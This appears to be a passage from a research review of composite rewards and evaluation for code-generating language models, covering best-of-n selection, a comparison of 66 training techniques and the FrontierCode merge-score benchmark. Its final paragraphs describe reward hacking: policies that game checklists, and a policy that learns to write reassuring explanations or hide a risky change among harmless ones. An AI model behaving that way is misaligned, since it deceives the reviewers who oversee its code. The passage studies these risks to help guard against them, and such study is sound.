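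The evidence of harm is narrower than the table may suggest. The smaller Gemma's fall of 3.7 points on HumanEval+ is within the margin of error of about 4.0. Kadam also used different temperatures, which control how varied the samples are, for single programs (0.2) and best-of-n (0.8). In a control run on the three open models, lowering the best-of-four temperature to 0.2 raised HumanEval+ scores by 0.4 to 1.7 points, so the higher temperature probably accounts for part of the fall. Between 4 and 16 programs, the temperature stayed the same and the larger model lost 3.1 points, about the size of the margin of error.

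Best-of-four did not lower the score of either Gemma model on the new contests. Selecting from 16 programs instead of generating only one raised gpt-oss-120b's HumanEval+ score from 81.3% to 87.0%. That model started with more incorrect programs, so the gate probably had more to remove.

The ranker also had no component for speed. With 16 programs instead of one, Opus 5.5's efficiency score, based on instruction counts, fell from 78.1 to 74.3, while the smaller Gemma's rose from 73.4 to 77.8. A quality missing from the composite won't always get worse, but if it does, the composite score won't reflect the decline.

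Developers can make the same check before they train a policy by using the proposed composite to select from 1, 4 and 16 programs, then evaluating the selected programs with hidden tests and other held-out measures. If the results get worse as the number of programs rises, training on the composite is probably risky, because it can push the policy further towards the same outputs. Passing the check is weaker evidence that training is safe, since training can also produce outputs that the original model would almost never write.

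### Sixty-six techniques on one model

To see whether the ten techniques were a poor selection, Kadam ran 66 published techniques on the larger Gemma. These included REAL (Yao et al.) and Afterburner (Du et al.), both trained with additive rewards. Of the 52 implementations that Kadam could check against a published result, 48 came within 5% of it.

Of the 66 methods, 51 improved every measure of the quality they targeted compared with a single program. But only one, a self-refinement method called CodeChain, beat best-of-n on its main target by more than the 95% interval. Twenty-two did worse than best-of-n by more than the interval, and the other 43 differed from it by less. With 66 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two such wins, so CodeChain's result is weak evidence that it is better than best-of-n.

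This comparison puts trained models at a disadvantage, because most of them used one call per task while the baseline used about four. Three of the ten training techniques had better average results than a two-call baseline on all their target measures, but none did against the four-call baseline. Training is attractive mainly because a developer pays for it once and then gets better code from every call, so a developer who expects to generate millions of programs might reasonably prefer a trained model that only equals best-of-two.

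The choice of measure also affected the results. Of the 29 techniques aimed at security, 23 triggered fewer warnings from a rule-based detector than the baseline did, but only six produced a larger share of programs that were both correct and secure. All 22 efficiency techniques produced code that ran faster than a single program on a timed benchmark, but only nine improved the score based on instruction counts. For correctness, 58 of the 66 techniques scored below a single program on older problems that the model had probably seen, while 44 scored above it on newer ones. Many of these differences are small, but two studies that each used only one measure could easily reach opposite conclusions.

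### Would a maintainer merge the change?

Even good tests and analysers miss much of what matters to the people who maintain the code. Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark therefore assesses whether a project's maintainer would merge a change. Lu and colleagues, who introduced the first version in June 2026, wrote the grading criteria with maintainers of 36 open-source projects. A change that fails a required criterion, such as fixing the bug or staying within the scope of the task, scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the proportion of all the criteria that it meets, weighted by the value given to each.

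The benchmark includes checks that ordinary tests leave out. It runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there has not detected the problem. It can also limit which files a change touches and how many lines it adds. To find loopholes, each task's author tries to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version of the benchmark, which uses the same combination of held-out tests and maintainers' criteria.

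When the benchmark launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks but only 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Kadam lists a later score of 54.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 on version 1.1, reported by Anthropic, but warns that developers' own figures come from different settings and are not directly comparable. All these scores predate FrontierCode 2.0.

A merge score needs separate security tests because a maintainer's criteria can catch a vulnerability only if the maintainer thought to include a check for it. On FrontierCode, Kadam found that frontier models scored only 1 to 8 points below the rate at which their changes were correct. On SusVibes, a benchmark of security in real repositories, the same models' per-task pass rates were 38 to 44 percentage points lower for the security tests than for the functional tests.

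FrontierCode's score is also a gated weighted sum, like many composite rewards, and a language model judges some of its criteria. Cognition keeps the tasks private, which makes them harder to memorise. But it offers the evaluation to model developers, who could keep whichever checkpoint scores highest or train on similar criteria. The medical experiments in the previous section show the risk, since training on written checklists raised the checklist scores while the answers became less appropriate.

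Blind review of new changes, as in METR's study, is harder to game because reviewers can object to problems that no checklist mentions. Such review is too slow to use at every training step, and a policy rewarded for maintainers' approval might also learn to write reassuring explanations or hide a risky change among many harmless ones. Developers who collect these reviews therefore need to keep some out of both training and checkpoint selection.
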